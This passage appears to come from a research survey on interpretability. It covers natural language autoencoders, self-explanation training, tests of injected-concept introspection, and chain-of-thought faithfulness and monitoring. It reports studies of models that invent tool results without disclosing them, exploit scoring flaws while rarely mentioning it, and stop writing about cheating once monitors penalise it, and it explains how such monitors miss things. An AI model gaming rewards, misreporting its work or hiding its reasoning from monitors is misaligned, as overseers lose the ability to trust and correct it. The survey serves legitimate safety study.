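NLAs can also rely on the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations sometimes quote the input word for word, although they are too short to copy all of it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a version that takes in activations from 12 neighbouring tokens. Its explanations contained runs of 11.2 copied tokens on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the original document, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64. The NLA reached about 0.8, so copying could account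 for most of its score.

The best reply to the charge comes from Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw or secret. Each of four open models had three versions, each trained to hint at one secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The researchers gave all three versions the same prompts, none of which contained the secret words, and applied an NLA trained only on the original model.

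On this identical text, the explanations named the version's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion can't explain three different answers from one text, so the NLAs must have gotten the word from the activations. But the secret was a single word that each model had been trained heavily to think about. A subtle plan may be much harder to find, and the result doesn't show that any particular explanation goes beyond the text.

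### Tests closer to a real investigation

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to test whether NLAs could help with the kind of question an investigator might ask. Their first tests concerned latent knowledge, or things a model has picked up but doesn't report when asked. The tests covered the age of a blog's author, the period when a book was written, and the native language of a student writing in English.

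The researchers asked Qwen about each of these in 32 different wordings, giving it either the original document or only NLA explanations of four to eight activations from it. Qwen did better with the explanations for almost every wording. It should have done worse with them if they were just a poor copy of the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the document alone, so the NLA had not revealed anything that a stronger model couldn't work out from the text.

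Another test measured whether an NLA's explanation could reveal why a model had made a mistake. The researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square marking the correct answer, then one with the square marking a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to find out whether the square had caused the error. A judge model then had to determine the same thing from the NLA's explanation. Performance on this test rose early in training and then leveled off, and none of the researchers' improvements to the method helped much.

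Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activation may not contain the answer. The question is about what Qwen would have done without the square, and a record of what it did with the square does not necessarily show that.

They also gave Qwen office tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without disclosing it. Some of the NLA's explanations contained phrases that indicated this, such as "mock license records". The false alarm rate was about 1% on transcripts without invented results. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the researchers didn't use this test to compare versions of the method.

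### Changing the recipe

Some information is easier to find at other layers. For six of the secret-word models, the standard NLA named the word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer than the one it was trained on. Bazzani and Mossing therefore trained a version that takes in 28 layers at once but still rebuilds only one. It did about as well as the standard version, or better, on nearly everything. They then added a summary of activations from earlier in the text, which helped identify the period of a book.

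The researchers also tried to reduce confabulation directly, by having Claude reward claims it could verify and penalize those it could show to be false. Doing this throughout training made the explanations vague. One described a passage about a university's Korean language programme as an "academic event or presentation announcement", which is less likely to be false but also less useful. Applying the reward only for the last 50 rounds made the claims substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere, except that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected.

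In the first 100 rounds of training, every score improved greatly. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at finding secret words and injected concepts, but got worse at identifying a book's period and at describing how Qwen had solved a maths problem. Reconstruction kept improving throughout.

This is direct evidence that better reconstruction does not always make explanations more useful. Bazzani and Mossing think that the verbalizer, which has a limited number of words, may replace facts that matter to an investigator with facts that help the reconstructor. Developers who stop training when the FVE levels off may therefore end up with a worse tool than they had earlier in training.

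### Silent mathematics

Bazzani and Mossing's maths test is similar to one by Hu and Greenblatt (2026), who wanted to know whether NLAs could reveal reasoning that a model never writes down. They gave three open models about 900 competition problems, mostly at school level, and had them answer immediately. They then looked at the NLA's explanation of the last activation before the answer.

Some explanations were impressive. For a problem about finding the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the explanation for Gemma 3 27B contained the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2, along with some irrelevant material. Most explanations were much less coherent. They often mixed a plausible method or the right answer with several others, so a reader who didn't already know the answer couldn't have picked it out.

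Explanations of mistakes were even rarer. Of 763 wrong answers from Gemma, only two came with a reasonably clear indication of what had gone wrong. One problem asked for the smallest n such that 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, but Gemma said 561. The NLA's text mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, the smallest of which is 561.

When the researchers corrected the text and steered with the difference, Gemma gave the right answer. But in a set of similar cases, steering with a direction taken from a different problem also fixed about 17% of the errors. Another model could guess the mistake without seeing the explanation. Hu and Greenblatt could not rule out that the verbalizer had guessed the problem and the answer and then made up the steps between them. Many of the problems were too hard for the models, so there may have been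 little reasoning to find.

### Fine-tuned models and the cost of reading

Developers change their models often, so an NLA that worked only on the exact model it was trained for would quickly become useless. Torrielli and colleagues' secret-word tests show that an NLA can still work after light fine-tuning. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured this with FVE and found that, on lightly fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models, the original NLA rebuilt activations about as well as before, and sometimes better. On versions of the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, the FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts related to the fine-tuning. On a coding version of Qwen trained on trillions of additional tokens, the NLA was no longer usable.

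The researchers also used NLAs to look for changes made by fine-tuning. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation at the same token and had the verbalizer describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the model organisms, often from tokens before the user's message. It worked less well on models trained to give harmful advice. An AI investigator using the NLA averaged 2.67 out of 5 at identifying the changes, compared with 3.18 for one using an activation oracle and 1.80 for one that could only talk to the models.

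The amount of computation required is a more basic obstacle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics chips for the reinforcement learning stage of training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B. Once trained, the Claude NLAs write about 500 tokens for each token they explain. The researchers consider it impractical to explain every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, and transcripts from AI agents can easily exceed that length.

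Investigators therefore have to choose which token positions to read. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million explanations to find out which positions were most likely to be informative. A simple rule based on the layout of the conversation, such as whether a token belonged to the user's message or to the markers around it, usually worked better than signals from inside the model. On three of four datasets, reading 5% of positions found at least one relevant explanation nearly as often as reading all of them, although random choice did just as well on one of the three. On the fourth dataset, which contained lies told by the models, reading 5% found a relevant explanation 81% as often as reading every position.

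Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over a stretch of text and explaining the average. Averaging made invented results easier to detect because the signs of invention were spread over many tokens, but only if the stretch was no longer than the invented passage. It made secret words harder to find because their signal was concentrated at the start of the reply and averaging diluted it.

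All of these methods describe a state at one point in the network and leave out how the model reached it. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao tried to fill this gap by training a verbalizer on the difference between what enters a stack of layers and what leaves it. In a first test on a half-billion-parameter model, the reconstructions reached an FVE of 0.50. Of 100 explanations checked, 20 both predicted a plausible continuation and correctly described which tokens the layers had made more or less likely.

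## Training a model to report on itself

Activation oracles and NLAs describe a model from outside. Asking the model itself would be simpler for users, but they can't rely on the answer, as Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 shows. Ordinary training doesn't check a model's explanation against what the network did.

Self-explanation training uses experiments to check what a model says about itself. Researchers establish facts about a model by experiment, fine-tune the model to state such facts, and test it on new cases. Suppose a multiple-choice question ends with "Hint: A" and the model answers A. The researchers delete the hint and ask again. If the model now answers B, the correct reply to "Would your answer change without the hint?" is "Yes, to B". A program can produce thousands of such examples without anyone judging what the model was thinking.

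In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li argues for this approach using the example of a model that diagnoses acid reflux. To find out whether their own suggestion swayed the diagnosis, a user today would need special tools and the skill to use them. Li wants the user to be able to ask the model in the same chat and get a true answer.

### Three kinds of fact

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to state three kinds of fact about themselves.

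One task was to describe what a feature encodes. The researchers took SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B from Neuronpedia, a public database with automatically generated labels. They trained a copy of Llama to write a feature's label when given a prompt with the feature's direction in place of a token, much as an activation oracle takes in an activation. For a feature active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer would be "city names".

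The researchers had a second model use each description to predict the feature's activity, then scored the description by how well the predictions correlated with the real activity. On features left out of training, the trained model's descriptions scored 0.45, slightly better than the 0.43 for labels from the database that supplied its training data. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 0.34. A correlation of 0.45 still leaves much of the features' activity unexplained. The trained model also worked on whole activations, which it had never trained on.

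The researchers also trained the model to predict whether changing an activation would change the output, and what the output would be. For example, they ran a model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the output switched from France to Italy. Qwen3-8B got both parts of the prediction right 64.0% of the time, up from 5.0% before training. However, a version that never received the replacement activation still scored 59.9%, so the model could work out most of the answers from the rest of the prompt.

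The last kind was about which input words mattered, and the researchers tested it with hints like the one above. They chose the questions so that the hint changed the answer about half the time. Before training, Qwen predicted a change in only 0.4% of cases. After training, it correctly predicted both whether its answer would change and the new answer 62.7% of the time, up from 30.2%. Llama did not improve on this measure, scoring 21.0% before training, when it mostly just repeated the hint, and 18.2% after.

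The training needs fairly little data. Llama reached 71% of its final score for describing features, as graded by a judge model, with 0.8% of the full training set. That subset had about 1,000 features per layer, or tens of thousands in all.

### Does a model know more about itself than others do?

A model could score well on these tests just by being good at guessing how language models behave. Researchers therefore look for privileged access, meaning that a model explains itself better than another model can with the same training data and resources. To test for it, they train a second model on the same facts about the first and compare the two. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen and Llama, using the chat version of Llama for the hints:

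| Fact to predict | Model it concerns | Correct when explaining itself | Correct when the other model explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing an activation | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Effect of changing an activation | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 14.6% |
| Effect of removing a hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 33.1% |

Three of the four comparisons favour self-explanation, but Qwen predicted the effect of hints on Llama much better than Llama did. Li and colleagues point out that each model still explained itself better than it explained the other. This is weaker evidence, since one model may be harder to predict than the other.

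For feature descriptions, the researchers also compared Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.1 70B. When each described whole activations of the 8B model, the 8B model scored 0.50 and the 70B model scored 0.13. This gap is weaker evidence of privileged access than it looks, because the 70B model uses longer activations and needed a learned conversion to take in those of the 8B model. When the researchers first trained the conversion to align the two models' activations, the 70B model's score rose to 0.34, and on SAE features it matched the 8B model.

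Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, also did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B at describing Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the advantage in describing features therefore seems to come from having similar activations, which a closely related model can also have. This advantage is still useful for getting cheap labels. On the small training set, Qwen reached only 35% of its final score.

### Explanations that keep up with a changing model

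Training a model to explain itself changes its behaviour, so the explanations it learns from can go out of date. Repeatedly rerunning the experiments to get new ones would take a lot of compute. Li and colleagues instead trained a copy of the model to explain the frozen original.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this may often be unnecessary. They recorded how Qwen3-8B answered questions with and without a hint, and trained it on the resulting explanations. A second term in the loss discouraged changes in its answers:

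loss = error on the explanations + λ × change from the original answer probabilities

The answers still changed on roughly a fifth of the questions. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B either way. The training data teaches it to report that removing the hint would change its answer. If it instead reports that its answer would stay the same, it describes its own behavior correctly, even though the report would be false of the original model.

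This is mostly what happened. The trained model's explanations matched its own current behaviour about 88% of the time and the original model's 78.5% of the time. Where the two models behaved differently, the explanations matched the trained model's behaviour in 79% of cases. That figure was 82% for a model that judged people's conduct in Reddit posts, where the cue was whether the story was in the first or third person, and 63% for a model whose refusals could depend on the role a user claimed to have. Guo and colleagues call the effect introspective coupling.

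The changed model had a real advantage in explaining itself. To check whether training had just made its behaviour easier to explain, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen to explain the changed model, and this copy scored only 78.5%.

The explanations don't have to come from the same model. The researchers replaced Qwen's explanations with ones about Llama, which agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases, and still trained Qwen to keep its original answers. Qwen again described its own behaviour better than that of either model, though its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

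Coupling fails under several conditions. Without the term that discourages changes in behaviour, the model drifted much further, and its explanations matched its old behaviour better than its new one. A λ of 0.005 was enough to prevent this. In another experiment, the researchers kept updating the training explanations to match the model's current behaviour but randomly made a fixed share of them wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were right. At 60% or less, the model's explanations matched neither its old nor its new behaviour well.

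The 70% threshold is hard to reconcile with the success of the Llama explanations, unless consistent errors do less damage than random ones. Guo and colleagues also found that changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, gave results that their account doesn't predict, and they call the account incomplete.

The training also needs examples on which the model behaves in different ways. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request whatever the user's role, the correct explanation is almost always "would not change", and the model can learn to repeat that answer without using any information about itself.

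Coupling can extend to behaviour that the model acquires later. Alongside Qwen's usual explanation training, the researchers trained it to give particular answers to nonsense questions, but gave it no explanations of those answers. Its explanations of its behaviour were then 90.5% correct on these questions and 79.8% correct on new nonsense questions. But the researchers trained and tested each model on only one kind of cue, so nobody knows whether broader training would work as well.

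### Explaining surprising behaviour in real conversations

Hints are convenient because researchers know the possible cause in advance, whereas a user who asks why a model wrote insecure code does not. In 2026, researchers tried to get closer to the user's situation by having an AI agent look for odd behaviour in models' responses to thousands of real user prompts. The agent then edited the prompts and reran them until it had isolated a cause. In one case, Google's Gemma kept misreading a short function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". The error almost disappeared when the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

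The researchers used these investigations to train two models, Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B. Training them to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour improved both models, including on hints, which the training had not covered. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words, which is what a user would want, helped much less. On hints, it clearly improved only the larger model, from 0.59 to 0.68, where guessing would give about 0.5.

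They found no privileged access. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse also held. Both did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and only read the transcripts. This conflicts with what Li and colleagues found for the same two models, and the reason is unclear. So far, at least in realistic cases, a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be no better than a careful outsider's guess.

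### Rewarding candour

Researchers can also reward a model for good explanations instead of giving it correct ones to copy. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this for the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which often leaves out what influenced the answer. They added cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" to questions. A second model read the reasoning and predicted what the first model would answer without the cue, and they used these predictions as a training signal. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses much the same idea to test models.

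When the reasoning misled the simulator, the model rewrote that reasoning to state whether the cue had mattered, and the researchers kept the new version only if it led the simulator to predict correctly. Training made the successful versions more likely and the misleading ones less likely. Rewriting was five times as efficient as relying on the model to produce good reasoning by chance. The aim was to make the model disclose when it deferred to professors, not to stop it from deferring.

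For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the training raised the simulator's score by 35 points on questions with cues. The score penalizes both missed influences and wrongly reported ones, so a model can't do well by always saying the cue influenced it. The gain was only 2 points on more general changes, such as asking the same question about something else, and the improvement did not carry over to cues against an answer instead of for one. The model seems to have learned mainly to report one kind of influence.

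*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more direct reward. At each training step, an experiment determines which factors changed the model's decision, and the model is rewarded for mentioning those factors and leaving out the rest. One hypothesis the paper sets out to test is that this training will carry over to new kinds of factors.

A related aim is to get models to admit misconduct. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method called confessions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises it as having the model write a separate report after its main answer, with a reward for honesty that doesn't depend on how well the model did the task. A model that cheated can therefore earn the full reward for its report by admitting that it cheated. If confessing reduced the model's reward, training would teach it not to confess. OpenAI's models failed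 to report only a small share of their misbehaviour.

Self-report fine-tuning, another method from 2025, trained models to admit factual mistakes. The models then also became more likely to admit hidden objectives when tested. *Split Personality Training* points out that both methods alter the weights a model uses for ordinary work, which could make the model worse at that work. Its own method instead puts the honest reporting in a small set of extra weights that stay switched off while the model answers. Counterfactual reflection training, by contrast, uses reports to change how a model acts.

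Confessions mostly describe what a model did, which an observer could often see in the transcript. Training a model to confess can lead it to disclose more of the information it already has without improving its ability to detect its own internal processes.

### Noticing an injected concept

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about introspection even in people, and some regard it as an elaborate illusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). In language models, researchers can at least control the internal state to be detected. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models could detect a concept he had added to their activations.

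To get a direction for "bread", for instance, he recorded the model's activation after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, added the direction to the residual stream, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

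The order matters because the added direction makes the word "bread" more likely, and a model that has written "I am thinking about" may finish with "bread" for that reason alone. Answering "yes" first should require more than this, since a direction for bread has no obvious connection with "yes".

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, and it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection.

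In another experiment, Lindsey tested Opus 4.1 without asking it about injections. He inserted the word "bread" into one of the model's replies where it made no sense, and the model then said the word was an accident. When he also added the "bread" direction to the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier internal activity.

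Later studies used open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two very large ones. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, concentrated on Gemma 3 27B, and *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that can also process images. All of them found models that noticed injections much more often than they could name them:

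| Model | Tested by | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, best layers | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Macar and colleagues | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | Macar and colleagues | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

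About 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses about the injected concept were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could partly identify what was in their activations, their wrong guesses should instead resemble the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but can't identify it. They attribute correct guesses to ordinary steering, which makes the injected word more likely.

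*Did I See It or Think It?* found mixed evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injected concepts but named only 3.3%, fewer than the 8.7% it named when only steering could have caused it to name them. But when Gemma 3 27B was asked about its thoughts, it named the concept more often than steering alone could explain.

Macar and colleagues traced the detection in Gemma to a simple mechanism. One group of features makes the model answer "No" by default. Many kinds of injection activate other features, in earlier layers, that suppress the first group. The mechanism is missing from the base model, the version before fine-tuning, which reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. In OLMo, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

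The last row of the table suggests that models detect more than they report. Fine-tuning seems to teach models to deny having thoughts, and removing the direction behind refusals made detection about six times as frequent. A small trained addition to the activations raised the detection rate by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. So a model's report of nothing unusual is weak evidence that it detected nothing.

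A simpler explanation for the detections would be that injections make a model say yes to anything. Lindsey found no rise in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald asked questions closer to the original and got more worrying results. In some of the settings where detection worked best, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were still well below the rates at which it reported real injections. For injections at many other layers, though, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

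Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested another explanation, that models react to anything odd. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported these prompts as injections. When the models had to choose between an odd prompt, an injection and neither, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly chose neither. Success in the original test therefore isn't evidence that a model can tell when someone has changed its activations. The results don't rule out introspection, since noticing a state and knowing where it came from are different abilities.

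### Telling self-knowledge from a good guess

The main worry about self-explanation training is that a model may learn what self-reports are supposed to sound like without basing them on its own internal processes. Accurate reports don't rule this out, because the expected answer is often true.

One useful control is to give the same task to a program that sees only the input. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B used examples in its prompt to predict labels that the researchers had computed from its own activations. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could do at least as well on some of these labels using only the numbers that represent the input words before any layer processes them. When they made other labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always guessing the more common label. Llama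 could therefore have succeeded by reading the text rather than by observing its own activations.

Another approach is to give a model a fact about itself that nobody could guess. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to choose between options, such as condos, using randomly chosen weights for each feature. The models could then report those weights fairly accurately, which an outsider who knew only how people usually choose condos could not have done. However, Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored the weights as facts about themselves during training, without observing their own decisions.

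The introspective coupling experiments rule out simple imitation of the training answers, because they use cases where those answers are wrong about the current model. Guo and colleagues also tested whether the behaviour and the explanation share a cause. They replaced activations with ones from a different question, once while Qwen was answering and once while it was explaining. Replacements that affected the answer more also tended to affect the explanation more, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was only 0.53 for the model trained without the term that discourages changes in behaviour. This is the most direct evidence that training can tie a model's reports to the computation behind its answers, though it covers only hints.

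Singh and colleagues require more than this for introspection. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation got too large would be accurate, and its report would depend on its internal state, but it would not represent that state as its own. A model could also predict what it would have answered without the hint by silently redoing the question, without any access to how it reached its first answer. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a hint affected the answer. It matters more for questions such as why a model refused or what it is trying to achieve, which the model can't answer just by redoing the task.

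Those are also the questions for which researchers have the fewest correct answers to train on. They can delete a hint and see how the model responds without it, but they can't label a hidden goal they haven't found. Guo and colleagues leave open whether a model that had learned to deceive would still report on itself accurately, and they recommend checking that a model's explanations are linked to its behaviour before using the explanations as evidence.

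## Written reasoning as a view of how a model decides

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes over thousands of tokens. This text, called the chain of thought, is in ordinary language, so a developer can read it to find out why a model refused a request or cheated on a test. How much the text reveals depends largely on whether the model needed to write it to reach its answer.

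### The page as working memory

A standard transformer produces each token with one pass through its layers. Each layer can build only on results from earlier layers, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can take in a row before it writes a token. For a longer calculation, the model has to use the text as part of the computation. It writes down an intermediate result, which becomes part of its input, and the next pass can use that result from the first layer on.

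A model doesn't need to write out its reasoning for a task it can do in a single pass, such as recalling a name. If it writes a paragraph of argument anyway, it may have already settled on the answer, and the argument may not show how it did so. One test is to cut the reasoning short, or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and found that the effect on the answer varied widely from task to task.

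Two examples in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrate the difference. In the first, researchers asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else in its reasoning. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. In the second, they asked how fast particles must travel for two-thirds of them to reach a detector, and told Astra to alternate capital and small letters. Astra did so, but the text still contained the whole calculation.

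The instructions differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the result is what one would expect if the first question needed only recall and the second needed several steps. OpenAI has also found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text.

### Planting a hint

The standard test of written reasoning uses planted hints like those in self-explanation training, for instance a note that appears to come from the answer key. If a model answers B without the hint and A with it, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. The score is a simple fraction:

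faithfulness = switches where the reasoning says the hint was used ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

Models pick tokens partly at random, so some answers would have changed even without the hint. Researchers can estimate how many by counting switches to options the hint didn't suggest.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The researchers also trained models in six artificial environments, each with a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

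Written reasoning still has some value as evidence, although these results are sometimes taken to mean that it has none. A model can copy an answer from a hint without any working, so the hint test measures whether the written reasoning mentions an influence that could easily be left out. The test is a poor guide to tasks that a model can't do without writing. But many of the influences people care about, such as a user's opinion or a tendency to please the grader, can probably affect an answer without being written down, as the hint can.

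### What a monitor can infer

A developer may not need the model to mention the hint, as long as a reader can tell that the hint mattered. Guan and colleagues (2025) call this more practical standard monitorability and built a set of tests for it. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, reads its reasoning and answers a question about what it did. The researchers then compare the monitor's answer with what the first model did.

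Some of the tests add a hint or make another controlled change, and the monitor has to determine whether that change influenced the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

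OpenAI summarizes the results with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

If a monitor catches 80% of the cases where a model cheated and clears 90% of those where it didn't, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged every case would catch all the cheating but clear none of the cases where the model didn't cheat, so it would score 0.

OpenAI ran this suite on Astra in 2026, using its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor. At most reasoning lengths, Astra scored lower than Sol both when the monitor saw only the reasoning and when it saw everything. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only actions and final answers. For both models, the monitor did much better when it could read the reasoning.

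Most of the drop occurs because Astra writes less, and more often writes nothing or almost nothing, so the monitor lacks the evidence it needs. At the medium setting for reasoning effort, Astra's text was much shorter than Sol's and its score was lower on almost every test. On several tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length.

On two tests it did not, including one that involved health questions and a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of it, an omission similar to that of the hints in 2025. Astra's final answers on this test mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so the answer was sometimes more informative than the reasoning.

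On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more openly described its own as a way around the constraint. OpenAI sees signs of motivated reasoning in this, but not clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

The scores can make a model that writes down every bad idea it rejects seem less trustworthy than one that writes little. At greater lengths, Astra did slightly better than Sol on those same coding tasks, but only because the monitor wrongly accused Sol. Sol had tried some hacks and then removed them, which looked suspicious to a reader of the reasoning.

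### Penalizing the text

If a developer finds talk of cheating in a model's reasoning and trains the model to stop producing it, the model may keep cheating without mentioning it.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a coding test and loses 0.5 if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. On a task it can't solve properly, giving up earns 0, a shortcut it mentions earns 0.5, and a shortcut it doesn't mention earns 1. Training therefore favours the unmentioned shortcut, so the penalty reduces mentions of shortcuts more reliably than it reduces their use. A developer who tracked only the reasoning would think the model had improved greatly.

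In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

Developers can avoid this by never penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, but that is difficult in practice. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, in at least its second such incident. Redwood argues that this greatly reduces confidence in the model's reasoning as a sign of its intentions. Readers can no longer assume that training left the reasoning unaffected,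 though the exposure alone doesn't show that the reasoning became misleading.

### Harder problems with nothing written down

The argument from working memory also weakens if models can do more in a single pass. Lindsey (December 2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team is now working more on using activations to find what models' written output leaves out.

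OpenAI found the same trend when it prevented Astra from reasoning in writing. Astra could still do far more tasks than earlier models could under the same restriction, including tasks where it had to answer immediately with a number and so could not work through the problem in its answer. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks Astra can do without written reasoning, measured by how long they take people, may have grown about tenfold. Models may therefore no longer need to write out their reasoning for some tasks that once required it.

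Astra also has more control over the reasoning it does write. To measure this, OpenAI gave models benchmark questions with instructions about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. Long reasoning is harder to control, so the fair comparison is between texts of similar length. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the models followed the instruction this often:

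| Model | Reasoning that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

A lower score is better, because a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase probably can't disguise what the reasoning contains either. OpenAI gave the models explicit instructions, so a high score shows only that a model can control its reasoning when told to. It is not evidence that Astra disguises its reasoning in ordinary use.

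OpenAI doesn't yet know why this control increased. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, so a penalty like the one Baker and colleagues tested is probably not the cause. Control rose during reinforcement learning, alongside the model's ability to work without writing out its reasoning. If the two are connected, a developer could never penalize the reasoning and still lose much of what the text reveals.

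Astra's design may matter too. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequential reasoning. The term generally means running the same layers several times before producing a token. A model built this way can take more steps without writing anything, so it depends less on written reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture don't account for the rise in control, but that leaves open how much they contribute to the greater ability to work without writing. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, suggests that some people have read too much into the reports about recurrent depth.

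The commentary still presents the overall picture as alarming. It describes reading a model's written reasoning as OpenAI's main bet for monitoring its models, and quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing".

### Keeping the reasoning worth reading

Despite these limits, written reasoning offers more for the compute it takes than any other source. Natural language autoencoders take too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript, whereas a monitor can read the whole transcript once. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool-using work, inside and outside the company, with a system that reads reasoning and actions together. Even so, OpenAI says this monitoring takes significant compute.

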